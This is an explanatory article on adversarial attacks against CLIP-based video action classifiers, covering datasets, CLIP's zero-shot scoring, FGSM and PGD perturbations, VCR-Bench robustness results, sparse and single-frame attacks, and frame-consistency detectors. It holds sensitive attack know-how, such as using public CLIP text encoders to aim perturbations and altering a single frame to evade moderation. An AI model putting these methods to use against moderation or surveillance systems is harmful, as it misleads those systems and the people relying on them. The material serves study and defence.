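# Adversarial attacks on CLIP-based video action recognition and the detection of altered frames

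## What are action recognition, CLIP and adversarial attacks?

Action recognition is the task of assigning a video clip one label from a list of human actions, such as "archery" or "brushing teeth". Neural networks learn to do this from labelled clips, and many of the newer ones start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. An adversarial attack changes a video's pixel values in a computed pattern, by amounts that a viewer would hardly notice, and can often make the network return the wrong action. Image classifiers have the same weakness. Researchers have responded with detectors, which try to separate altered videos from clean ones.

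An attacker might want a forbidden video to pass content moderation, or want a surveillance or sports-analysis system to record a different action from the one that took place. Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) describe these as possibilities, not recorded incidents, in *VCR-Bench*, a benchmark for attacks on video classifiers and defences against them. *Advancing Vision-based Human Action Recognition* (Shandilya, Kappan and colleagues, 2025) proposes CLIP for fall detection and patient monitoring in hospitals. If such a system mislabelled a fall as sitting down, no alarm would go off.

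### From a video to a label

An action recogniser rarely processes a whole video. In the sequence that Plinskiy and colleagues standardise, software decodes the file into frames, selects some of them, crops and resizes these to the network's input size, and passes them to the network. The network outputs one raw score for each action on its list. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the action with the highest probability becomes the label. If the software selected several groups of frames from the video, it combines their results into one label.

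The recogniser trained in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019) takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 602,112 numbers, and an attacker may be free to adjust all of them. An average clip in UCF-101, a widely used dataset, runs for 7.21 seconds at 25 frames a second, or about 180 frames, so one pass of 16 frames covers less than a tenth of it. Some recognisers take consecutive frames, while others cut the video into equal segments and take one frame from each. The choice matters to an attacker because changing a frame that the recogniser skips has no effect on the label.

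### The datasets

The table below lists the sizes of four public datasets that come up repeatedly. When studying attacks, how easily the action can be identified from the scenery alone matters at least as much as dataset size.

In UCF-101, which Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) compiled from YouTube videos, the setting reveals a lot about the action. A swimming pool suggests swimming even when no one is visible in it. Choi and colleagues took a network trained only to recognise types of place, added a linear classifier, and classified 59.7% of UCF-101 correctly, where guessing would get about 1%.

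Motion matters more for classifying clips in HMDB-51 than in UCF50, the forerunner of UCF-101. In *HMDB*, Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues (2011) classified clips from a coarse description of the scene in three frames, with 13.4% accuracy on HMDB-51 and 38.8% on UCF50. Part of that gap arises because HMDB-51 is harder, since their motion features also did worse on it (20.2% against 47.9%). The scene description was about a third less accurate than the motion features on HMDB-51 and about a fifth less accurate on UCF50, so the datasets do differ, but by less than the raw scores suggest. Even on HMDB-51, the scene description did well above the 2% that guessing would give.

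Kinetics-400 is much larger and more varied than UCF-101. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, took each clip from a different YouTube video. The UCF-101 clips all come from about 2,500 videos, and seven of them show the same person brushing their hair. Some Kinetics classes, such as the swimming strokes, can only be told apart by movement, while others, such as the wind instruments, are distinguished mostly by the object. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) reports that a standard classifier also relies heavily on the background, and that removing the background sharply lowers accuracy on a 50-class subset of Kinetics.

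The fourth dataset, 20BN-Jester, contains videos of hand gestures. Materzynska, Berger and colleagues (*The Jester Dataset*) had 1,376 people record the full set of gestures in front of their own computers, so the background does not reveal which gesture a person is making. Many of the gestures cannot be identified from a single frame. For example, "zooming in with two fingers" and "zooming out with two fingers" involve the same hand positions in opposite order.

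| Dataset | Clips | Classes | Clip length | Footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 13,320 | 101 | 7.21 seconds on average | YouTube |
| HMDB-51 | 6,766 | 51 | at least 1 second | Films, YouTube and other web video |
| Kinetics-400 | 306,245 | 400 | about 10 seconds | YouTube, one clip per video |
| 20BN-Jester | 148,092 | 27 | 3 seconds | People recording themselves |

(The count for HMDB-51 is the one in the original paper. The official download page, Serre Lab's *HMDB51*, now lists 6,849 clips.)

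These differences should also affect detection. Where the setting identifies the action, almost every clean frame yields the same label, so a frame that yields a different one stands out. In gesture videos, clean frames may well yield different labels when a model classifies them one at a time. A detection rate measured on UCF-101 therefore may not hold for Jester.

### How CLIP compares images with text

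CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining. OpenAI's paper on it, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes training on 400 million pairs of an image and its accompanying text. The model has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Because the two vectors have the same length, one can measure how closely they point in the same direction. The measure is cosine similarity,

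$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert},$$

where $v$ is the image vector and $t$ the text vector. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Training uses batches of image-text pairs. A batch of four pairs, for example, gives 16 combinations of an image and a text, of which four are real pairs and 12 are mismatches. Actual batches are far larger. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the mismatches. Nobody has to sort the images into categories first, which is why the training set could be so large.

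To use the trained model as a classifier, one writes each label as a short text, for example "A photo of a {label}.", and encodes all these texts. The model then encodes the image and computes its similarity $s_k$ to each label $k$. Softmax gives the probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a small number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the result. Researchers call this method zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on labelled examples from the dataset. Changing the list of actions only requires new text.

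Suppose a frame has similarities of 0.28 to "archery", 0.25 to "golf swing" and 0.20 to "playing violin". With $\tau$ at 0.01, the model's formula turns these invented similarities into probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.03%. If the first similarity falls by 0.02 and the second rises by 0.02, "golf swing" wins with 73%. A small change in similarity can therefore turn a confident right answer into a wrong one.

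CLIP processes single images. A CLIP-based video classifier, such as ActionCLIP in VCR-Bench, needs a way to combine frames and may also retrain parts of the model on video. The simplest approach is to label each frame separately, as Shandilya and colleagues did with UCF-101. For most actions, CLIP labeled many frames correctly, but it gave other labels to some frames from the same class, sometimes with high confidence. Frames of rope climbing, for instance, received several different labels. These videos had not been attacked, so a detector that treats disagreement between frames as a sign of tampering has to allow for the disagreement that occurs in unaltered videos.

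### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, computed to make a model give a wrong output. If $x$ is the original video, written as an array of pixel values, and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the model receives $x+\delta$. Random noise of the same size usually does little harm. $\delta$ is effective because the attacker chooses whether to raise or lower each pixel value so that the many small effects add up inside the network.

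The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed. The most common kind limits each value separately:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon.$$

Video files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs then divide by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. A budget of $\epsilon=8/255$ means that no stored value may change by more than 8, or about 3% of the full range. For a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. Values can't go below 0, so a value of 3 may be set anywhere from 0 to 11. Plinskiy and colleagues use this budget for their white-box attacks and describe it as a standard value.

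A limit on how much each pixel value can change, such as 8/255, does not limit how many values change. Within the same budget, an attacker may alter every pixel of every frame or only one corner of one frame, so papers should also state how many frames were altered. Some attacks do not fit this kind of budget, such as those that leave the picture intact and add a computed border around it.

### What the attacker knows and wants

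In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A gradient shows, for each pixel value, in which direction a small change would increase the model's error and how strongly. The attacker usually changes the pixel values by a small step in that direction, brings any value that exceeds the budget back within it, and repeats. VCR-Bench allows 20 such rounds.

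A black-box attacker does not have the model's weights. The attacker can send the system many slightly different versions of the video and use its answers to work out which direction to perturb the video in. This is slower, and VCR-Bench allows 200 rounds for it. The attacker can also try a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, and hoping it also works on the real one. Because OpenAI has released CLIP's weights, someone attacking a CLIP-based video classifier may well have the original encoders but not the finished classifier, which puts them between the white-box and black-box cases.

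Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder and succeeds only if the model gives the particular label the attacker chose. Someone evading moderation may accept any harmless label, but someone trying to frame a person on a surveillance recording needs a particular one.

Attacks on video also differ in how many frames they alter. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (Jia, Wei and Cao, 2019) distinguishes sparse attacks, which alter only some frames, from dense attacks, which alter all of them. An adversarial frame is one that carries a perturbation. The paper's detector relies on temporal consistency, the tendency of neighbouring frames, and of a model's outputs on them, to resemble each other. A sparse attack leaves clean frames next to altered ones for a detector to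 compare, whereas a dense attack leaves no clean frames.

These distinctions are independent, so an attack can be black-box, targeted and sparse at once. A universal perturbation is one that the attacker computes once and adds to many different videos. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence or detector in use, which makes it a much stronger test of a detector than an attack that ignores it.

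### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified videos that the attack causes the model to misclassify. If a model labels 80 of 100 clean videos correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it mislabel 60 of those 80, the attack success rate is 60/80, or 75%. The 20 videos that were wrong from the start do not count. Including them would give a failure rate of 80 out of 100, or 80%, assuming they stay wrong after the attack. For a targeted attack, only videos that receive the chosen label count as successes. If the attacker wanted "archery" and 20 of the 80 videos received that label, the rate is 25%, even if many of the others are also mislabeled.

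A detector can fail by missing attacked videos or by flagging clean ones, so evaluating it takes two measures. The true positive rate is the share of attacked videos it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean videos it flags. A detector usually gives each video a score and flags those that pass a threshold. If it flags 180 of 200 attacked videos and 10 of 200 clean ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. On a video platform where nearly all uploads are clean, a 5% false positive rate would mean a false alarm on about one upload in 20.

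Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Researchers show this trade-off with an ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Jia and colleagues judge their detector this way. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked video above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three attacked videos score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacked video has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.89. But if the operator tolerates no false alarms, the threshold must be 0.5 or higher, and the detector misses the attacked video that scored 0.4.

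## How does an attack change the prediction of a CLIP-based video classifier?

A CLIP-based video classifier picks the label whose text vector is closest in direction to the video's vector. To change the prediction, an attacker has to turn the video's vector away from the right label and towards a wrong one, using only small changes to pixel values. How those changes affect the video's vector depends on how the classifier combines the frames into a single vector, which varies between classifiers.

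### From separate frames to one video vector

The simplest solution is to average. Rasheed, Khattak and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuned CLIP Models are Efficient Video Learners*, built a classifier called ViFi-CLIP that runs CLIP's image encoder on each frame as if it were an unrelated photograph. If $r_j$ is the vector of frame $j$ and there are $T$ frames, the video's vector is

$$v=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} r_j .$$

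ViFi-CLIP is a version of CLIP with both encoders trained further on labelled videos from Kinetics-400. It reached 76.8% accuracy on UCF-101 without any training on that dataset, compared with 63.2% for plain CLIP. On HMDB-51, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 51.3%. However, ViFi-CLIP averages the frame vectors, so shuffling the frames doesn't change the resulting video vector.

ActionCLIP is older, and it is the only design that VCR-Bench identifies as CLIP-based. In *ActionCLIP*, Wang, Xing and Liu (2021) tried combining frames at three points. One version feeds patches from all the frames into the encoder together. Another passes part of each frame's features to its neighbours between the encoder's layers. The rest encode each frame separately, then combine the vectors by averaging or with a small extra network. For the text input, they put each label into 18 sentence templates. Their best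 model labelled 83.8% of Kinetics-400 correctly, using the average of its similarity scores over 30 views of each video (three crops of ten clips). To change that model's prediction, an attack has to shift the average over all 30 views.

X-CLIP, proposed in *Expanding Language-Image Pretrained Models for General Video Recognition* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2022), lets frames exchange information while the encoder is still processing them. Every frame has a "message token", a vector that summarises what the frame contains. In each layer, the message tokens of all frames interact, and each one then passes information from the other frames back to its own. Another small network combines the frame vectors at the end. These additions improve accuracy only modestly. On Kinetics-400 with eight frames, averaging the frame vectors alone gave 80.0%, adding the message tokens raised this to 81.2%, and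 adding the final network raised it to 81.7%.

In an ordinary CLIP image encoder, each patch of a picture uses information from the other patches of the same picture, a process called attention. *Open-VCLIP* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lets each patch also attend to the frames immediately before and after, without adding new parts to the model. The reach grows by one frame per layer, so in a 12-layer encoder a frame can influence the vectors of frames up to 12 positions away.

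Their other change concerns training. Fine-tuning on the 400 Kinetics labels tends to erase what CLIP knew about everything else: in the comparison that Rasheed and colleagues drew up, ActionCLIP scored only 58.3% on UCF-101 without training on it, which is below plain CLIP. Weng and colleagues therefore mix the fine-tuned weights with the original ones,

$$\theta=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{CLIP}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{video}},$$

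and they report 87.9% on UCF-101. The successor model in *Building an Open-Vocabulary Video CLIP Model with Better Architectures, Optimization and Data* (2023) keeps this mixing and also trains on machine-written captions, which cover far more than 400 phrases.

For an attacker, the main difference between these designs is how many frames' encodings one adversarial frame can change. In ViFi-CLIP, an adversarial frame changes only its own vector, which has a weight of $1/T$ in the average. In X-CLIP and Open-VCLIP, it can also change how the network encodes the clean frames around it.

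### The similarity gap

Whatever the design, the last step is the softmax that CLIP applies to single images, except that $s_k$ is now the cosine similarity between the video's vector $v$ and the text vector $t_k$ of label $k$. With only two labels, the probability of the first depends on nothing but the temperature $\tau$ and the gap between the two similarities:

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)/\tau}} .$$

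In the invented archery clip from the previous section, the similarities were 0.28 to "archery" and 0.25 to "golf swing", a gap of 0.03. At a temperature of 0.01, reducing that gap by 0.04 lowered the probability of "archery" from about 95% to about 27%. The label changes to "golf swing" once the gap falls below zero, so a reduction of slightly more than 0.03 would have been enough.

The temperature does not affect the point at which the classifier changes its answer. At 0.05 instead of 0.01, the same clip would get about 65% before the attack and 45% after it, and the classifier's confidence in its answer would be lower in both cases. ActionCLIP learns the temperature during training, so confidence scores from two models may not be comparable even when both use this formula.

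A small turn of the video's vector can be enough to change the prediction. Suppose the two text vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, so their tips are about 0.45 apart. If the video's similarity to one text is 0.03 higher than to the other, closing that gap takes a shift of about 0.03/0.45, or 0.07, in the right direction, which is a turn of roughly 4 degrees.

When a classifier averages frames, the shift an attacker needs in each altered frame depends on how many frames are altered. With eight frames of equal influence, moving the video's gap by 0.04 requires a shift of about 0.04 in every frame or about 0.32 in a single frame, which is larger than the clip's entire similarity to "archery".

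### FGSM and PGD

The attacker needs a way to find pixel changes that close the gap. The usual measure of the classifier's error is the cross-entropy loss, $L=-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. It is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and it grows as $p_y$ falls. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, write the white-box attack on CLIP as a search for the perturbation that makes this loss as large as possible within the budget:

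$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y).$$

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, approximates the answer in one step:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for every colour value in every selected frame. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, and the attacker raises the corresponding colour value by the full budget if the sign is positive or lowers it by the same amount if negative. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the label they want and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

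Such small changes are enough because their effects add up across many colour values. Eight frames of 224 by 224 pixels, one of the input sizes that Wang and colleagues used, contain 1,204,224 of these values. As a rough estimate, each needs to contribute only about 0.00000003 on average to move the gap by 0.04, if all the contributions have the same sign. If the signs were random, as in ordinary noise, the contributions would mostly cancel out, and the net effect would typically be about a thousand times smaller (the square root of 1.2 million is about 1,100).

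FGSM treats the network as if the gradient stayed the same over the whole step, which is only roughly true. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(i+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(i)}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(i)},y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a red value starts at 120, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then stays at 128. If the gradient changes sign before then, the value starts to decrease.

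One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all the selected frames of a video. If the classifier averages the frame vectors, the gradient has the same direction for every frame's vector. But the pixel changes that move a vector in that direction depend on what the frame contains, so the perturbations on two neighbouring frames may look different even when the frames look alike.

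Kim and Um used PGD to attack plain CLIP (ViT-B/32) on single frames from UCF-101. They allowed 100 steps of size 1 and a budget of 4, which is half of VCR-Bench's 8/255 if both are on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy fell from 61.6% to 0.0%, which means CLIP classified at most one of the 3,783 test frames correctly. They attacked an image model with no defence and no averaging over frames, so the result doesn't give a rate for video classifiers. It does show that CLIP's encoder has no built-in resistance for a video classifier to inherit.

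### What the label text gives away

One can work out which way the loss pushes the video's vector. If $\hat v$ is that vector scaled to length 1, and the text vectors also have length 1, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat v}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_k p_k t_k-t_y\Big).$$

With two labels, this gradient simplifies to $\frac{1-p_1}{\tau}(t_2-t_1)$, so the attack pushes the video's vector in the direction from the right label's text vector to the wrong label's. Most CLIP-based video classifiers compute these text vectors once from the label names and reuse them for every video. An attacker who knows them can therefore list the direction for each of the 159,600 ordered pairs of Kinetics-400 labels before seeing any video. The attacker then uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to find changes that move the video's vector in the chosen direction.

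A white-box attacker can read the last-layer weights for each action in an ordinary classifier, which has no text encoder, as easily as the text embeddings in a CLIP-based one. Text labels make a real difference only to an attacker who does not have the finished classifier. That attacker can download CLIP's text encoder and use it to turn the action names into directions. How closely these match the classifier's own directions depends on how much of CLIP the designers retrained.

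A classifier's label vectors match those of the public CLIP model best when its text encoder stays frozen, which Weng and colleagues describe as the usual practice. Their weight mixing also keeps the image encoder close to CLIP's. *EV-CLIP* (Jon, Jin and Kim, 2026) leaves the image encoder entirely unchanged and trains only small additions that reweight the pixels of each frame and summarise the frames in one extra vector. ViFi-CLIP and ActionCLIP retrain the text encoder, so their label vectors differ from the public ones.

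X-CLIP is an exception to the rule that the text vectors stay fixed. It starts with the label's vector $c$ and adds a correction $\tilde c$ computed from the video itself:

$$\hat c=c+\alpha\,\tilde c .$$

This $\alpha$ is a learned weight that starts at 0.1 and is unrelated to PGD's step size. The correction is meant to use what is in the video, such as water, to make "swimming" easier to tell apart from "running". It raised accuracy on Kinetics-400 from 81.7% to 82.3%. Altering the video now alters the label vectors too, so a list of directions prepared in advance is only approximate. A white-box attacker can include the correction in the gradient. The correction may even help the attack, since the same pixel changes can move both the video vector and the label vectors.

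Designers have a practical reason to leave the text encoder unchanged. In X-CLIP, Ni and colleagues found that retraining it improved accuracy on Kinetics-400 by only 0.1 percentage points, to 82.4%, while raising memory use during training from 6 to 22 gigabytes. Anyone may therefore be able to compute the label vectors of many classifiers in use, or at least the starting point for them. Whether that is enough to attack a classifier without access to its weights is a question about transfer attacks.

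### How ActionCLIP did in VCR-Bench

VCR-Bench tests ActionCLIP against the same attacks as other video classifiers. The software covers 30 models, 14 attacks and 10 defences, and Plinskiy and colleagues published results for 19 of the models on 100 random videos from Kinetics-400. They describe the attacks as targeted and adaptive, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the white-box attacks.

The table shows ten of the 19 models, in order of attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of all videos that the model still labels correctly after the attack.

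| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% |
| ActionCLIP | 66.91% | 72.38% | 18.48% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% |
| ILA | 79.64% | 66.17% | 26.95% |
| TimeSformer | 75.18% | 66.06% | 25.52% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% |
| ONE-PEACE | 71.09% | 60.66% | 27.96% |
| TSN | 67.84% | 58.41% | 28.21% |
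| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% |
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% |

ActionCLIP had the third-highest attack success rate and the second-lowest robust accuracy of the 19 models. R(2+1)D, an older convolutional network, did worse on both measures. VideoMAEv2, which learned by filling in hidden parts of videos, did better on both, as did ONE-PEACE, which Plinskiy and colleagues class with ActionCLIP as a multimodal model. The perturbations were faint. For ActionCLIP, the mean squared error was 8.53, so a typical colour value changed by about 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

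The 66.91% cannot come from a single run, because a share of 100 videos is always a whole number of percent. Plinskiy and colleagues averaged over all their attack runs, which may include runs where a defence altered the video and lowered accuracy before the attack. That could explain part of the gap between 66.91% and the 83.8% that Wang and colleagues reported, as could their use of 30 views. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap, since with 100 videos it would account for a deviation of about 9 points. TimeSformer also has a higher published figure, with Ni and colleagues listing 80.7% for a large version, 5.5 points above its result in VCR-Bench. Something about the benchmark's set-up seems to lower ActionCLIP's accuracy even on clean videos.

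This affects robust accuracy, which in every row equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. With its published accuracy and the same attack success rate, ActionCLIP would have a robust accuracy of about 23%, still below the average of the 19 models but no longer near the bottom.

The same arithmetic suggests that the success rates count any wrong label. Under strictly targeted scoring, only the attacker's chosen label would count as a success, so some videos would end up with another wrong label and the two shares would not add up, but they do.

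The averages also mix very strong attacks with weak ones. Across all models and without a defence, I-FGSM, a repeated form of FGSM that closely resembles PGD, succeeded 93.0% of the time. StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours, succeeded 9.6% of the time. Plinskiy and colleagues report this figure for seven attacks, which average 67.8%, or 77.5% without StAdv. A model's position in the table could therefore depend on which attacks were run on it, and Plinskiy and colleagues warn that some combinations of model and attack may be incompatible.

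ActionCLIP's runs may have differed from those of the other models. Attacks on it lasted 20.00 rounds on average, exactly the maximum for white-box attacks, while the averages for the other 18 models range from 10.96 to 18.86. The software stops an attack once it meets a stopping condition, and nearly three quarters of the attacks on ActionCLIP succeeded, so one would expect many of them to end early. Early stopping may not have worked for this model, or the model may have faced a different selection of attacks.

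### Which differences 100 videos can show

ActionCLIP labelled about 67 of the 100 clean videos correctly, and the attack success rate is calculated from those 67. If each video counted as a single success or failure, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could lie between roughly 62% and 83%. The 23-point gap between ActionCLIP and TAdaFormer is too large to attribute to the choice of videos, since its margin is about 15 points. The gaps between ActionCLIP and ONE-PEACE (12 points), VideoMAEv2 (6 points) and R(2+1)D (5 points) fall within their margins.

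These margins are probably too wide, because each video went through several attacks, which averages out some of the random variation, and all the models were tested on the same videos. Calculating them properly would require the results for each video. Even with narrower margins, dropping one weak attack can still shift a model's average by almost 10 points. It seems safe to say that TAdaFormer resisted these attacks better than ActionCLIP and that every model in the table is easy to attack with gradients, but the order in the middle of the table means little.

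Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that robustness depends more on how a model combines evidence across frames than on its size or pretraining. They point to TAdaFormer, which adapts its temporal processing to each video, and to the older TSN and TSM. This is plausible, but some of their results don't fit. TANet also has a module that adapts its temporal processing to each video, yet its attack success rate is 67.03%. Adding a component that relates distant frames raised TSM's rate from 54.91% to 64.22%. The models also differ in many ways besides how they combine frames, and the perturbations used against TAdaFormer were the most visible, with a mean squared error of 15.68.

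### Does starting from CLIP help or harm?

VCR-Bench names the architectures of its models but not the origin of their weights, so it doesn't show which results describe attacks on CLIP-based classifiers. ActionCLIP started from CLIP's weights. According to Ni and colleagues, the standard versions of TimeSformer, UniFormer, Video Swin and MViTv2 started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. UniFormerV2, ILA and TAdaFormer may also have started from CLIP, since all three are recent designs that can build on a pretrained image encoder.

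The answer depends on whether those three models have CLIP weights. The four ImageNet models have an average attack success rate of 66.0%. If ActionCLIP is the only model with CLIP weights, CLIP appears to increase vulnerability, since ActionCLIP's rate is 72.4%. If the other three also have them, the CLIP group's average drops to 64.2%, and CLIP appears to reduce vulnerability slightly. That group would also include both one of the most vulnerable models in the table and the most resistant one, so the starting weights probably wouldn't determine how vulnerable a model is. Given the uncertainties above, neither difference is large enough to show that CLIP weights have an effect.

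Kim and Um's result for plain CLIP shows that vision-language pretraining offers no protection against an attacker who has the weights. It is not yet known whether it makes a video classifier easier to attack than other kinds of pretraining do. A fair test needs models that differ only in their pretraining, and Ni and colleagues have already trained a suitable set. They started X-CLIP's image encoder from three different sets of pretrained weights. Accuracy on clean Kinetics-400 videos was 75.9% with the smaller version of ImageNet, 79.8% with the larger one and 82.3% with CLIP. Running PGD on all three models, with the same perturbation budget and the same clips, would separate the effect of the pretraining from that of the architecture.

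## How many frames does an attacker have to alter?

On several convolutional networks, altering one frame in 32 is enough to change the label of most videos. For a CLIP-based video classifier, the number of frames an attacker must alter depends on how the classifier combines them. Researchers developed the best-known sparse attacks on older kinds of network. How an attack spreads its changes over time also determines what a detector can find, because comparing a frame with its neighbours only helps if the attack changed them differently.

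### The cost of leaving frames clean

Take a classifier that encodes each frame separately and averages the vectors, as ViFi-CLIP does. Let $g_j$ be frame $j$'s similarity to the right label minus its similarity to the wrong one. If all the frame vectors have the same length, the choice between the two labels depends on whether the average

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} g_j$$

is above or below zero. An attacker who wants to lower $\bar g$ by $\Delta$, but alters only $k$ of the $T$ frames, has to lower $g_j$ in each altered frame by $T\Delta/k$.

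To lower the average similarity difference by 0.04 in the invented archery clip, an attacker has to lower it by 0.04 in all eight frames, 0.08 in four, 0.16 in two, or 0.32 in one. Suppose every frame starts at 0.03. If the attacker alters only one, that frame ends up at −0.29 while the other seven stay at 0.03. The average is then −0.01, the same as if all eight frames were at −0.01.

A shift of 0.32 is large for one frame. If the two text vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the frame's vector would have to turn by at least 44 degrees, compared with about 5 degrees for a shift of 0.04. These text vectors are also 0.447 apart, so no frame's difference can fall below −0.447. If the clip had 16 frames, the differences of the 15 clean ones would add up to 0.45, and no change to the remaining frame could turn "archery" into "golf swing".

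Real clips are less uniform. Some clean frames may already score higher for the wrong label, which makes the attack easier. A frame with a longer vector also counts for more if the classifier averages the vectors before scaling them to length 1. Kim and Um's attack on plain CLIP shows that an attacker can easily change the label of a single frame. It does not show how far past the boundary between two labels the attacker can push that frame, which matters because the altered frames have to outweigh the clean ones.

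### Sparse attacks and recurrent networks

The dilution disappears if the network passes information from one frame to the next. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, attacked networks of this kind. A convolutional network encodes each frame as a vector $r_t$, and a recurrent network reads these vectors in order while updating a memory:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},r_t).$$

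A perturbation in frame 1 changes $h_1$, which changes $h_2$, and so on, even if every later frame is clean.

Their attack looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_{2,1}-L(x+M\cdot\delta,\,y),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_{2,1}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\delta_t\rVert_2 .$$

The mask $M$ is 1 in frames that the attacker may alter and 0 elsewhere, $L$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label $y$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty on the perturbation's size. The $\ell_{2,1}$ norm is the sum of the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norms in each frame, so penalising it favours perturbations concentrated in few frames. Suppose a perturbation has size 1 in each of four frames. Its $\ell_{2,1}$ norm is 4 and its ordinary $\ell_2$ norm is 2. Replacing it with a perturbation of size 2 in a single frame leaves the $\ell_2$ norm unchanged but halves the $\ell_{2,1}$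 norm.

On UCF-101 clips of 40 frames, altering the first eight frames fooled the network every time. Four frames were enough for 91.8% of the videos, and a single frame for 59.7%. The attack doesn't limit how much each pixel value can change, and the perturbation grew as fewer frames were altered. The average change was about 28 times as large with one altered frame as with all 40, so these rates don't show how often altering one frame would work under a limit such as 8/255.

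In examples where Wei and colleagues altered only the first eight frames, the errors spread to the network's running predictions for later, clean frames. The effect can fade, though. In one of the four examples they show, the network labelled the last four frames correctly again.

They also replaced the recurrent part with simple averaging, the closest design they tested to ViFi-CLIP. With 20 of the 40 frames altered, the attack succeeded on 87.3% of videos, against 95.2% for a basic recurrent network and 100% for LSTM and GRU, two recurrent designs with longer memories. This is the order we would expect if averaging dilutes the effect of the altered frames. But the test is mild, because with half the frames altered, each one only has to move twice as far as it would if all 40 were altered.

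Sparse attacks can alter fewer frames if they choose them well. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack for Video via Gradient-Based Keyframe Selection*, rank frames by gradient size and select them in order until they account for a set share of the total gradient size, 30% for untargeted attacks. They attacked an LSTM-based network and C3D, a convolutional network, using one correctly classified video per class from UCF-101 and HMDB-51. All the attacks succeeded, and the untargeted ones altered about three of the 16 frames on average. (The paper defines its "sparse rate" of about 80% as the share of altered frames, but a 30% threshold rules that out, so it must be the share left clean.) On UCF-101, attacks took an average of 35 rounds against the LSTM-based network and 114 against C3D, which again suggests that recurrence helps the attacker.

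### One frame is often enough for a 3D convolutional network

A 3D convolutional network applies filters that cover several neighbouring frames at once, so its frames do not have separate influence either. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, tested three such networks on 4,000 videos from Kinetics-400. Their attack maximises the same loss as PGD, but with the perturbation confined to one frame $i$:

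$$\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon\ \text{ and }\ \delta_t=0\ \text{ for } t\ne i .$$

The attack used 30 iterations of I-FGSM to alter each network's most vulnerable frame. The table gives its success rate for four perturbation budgets on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Model | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
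| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

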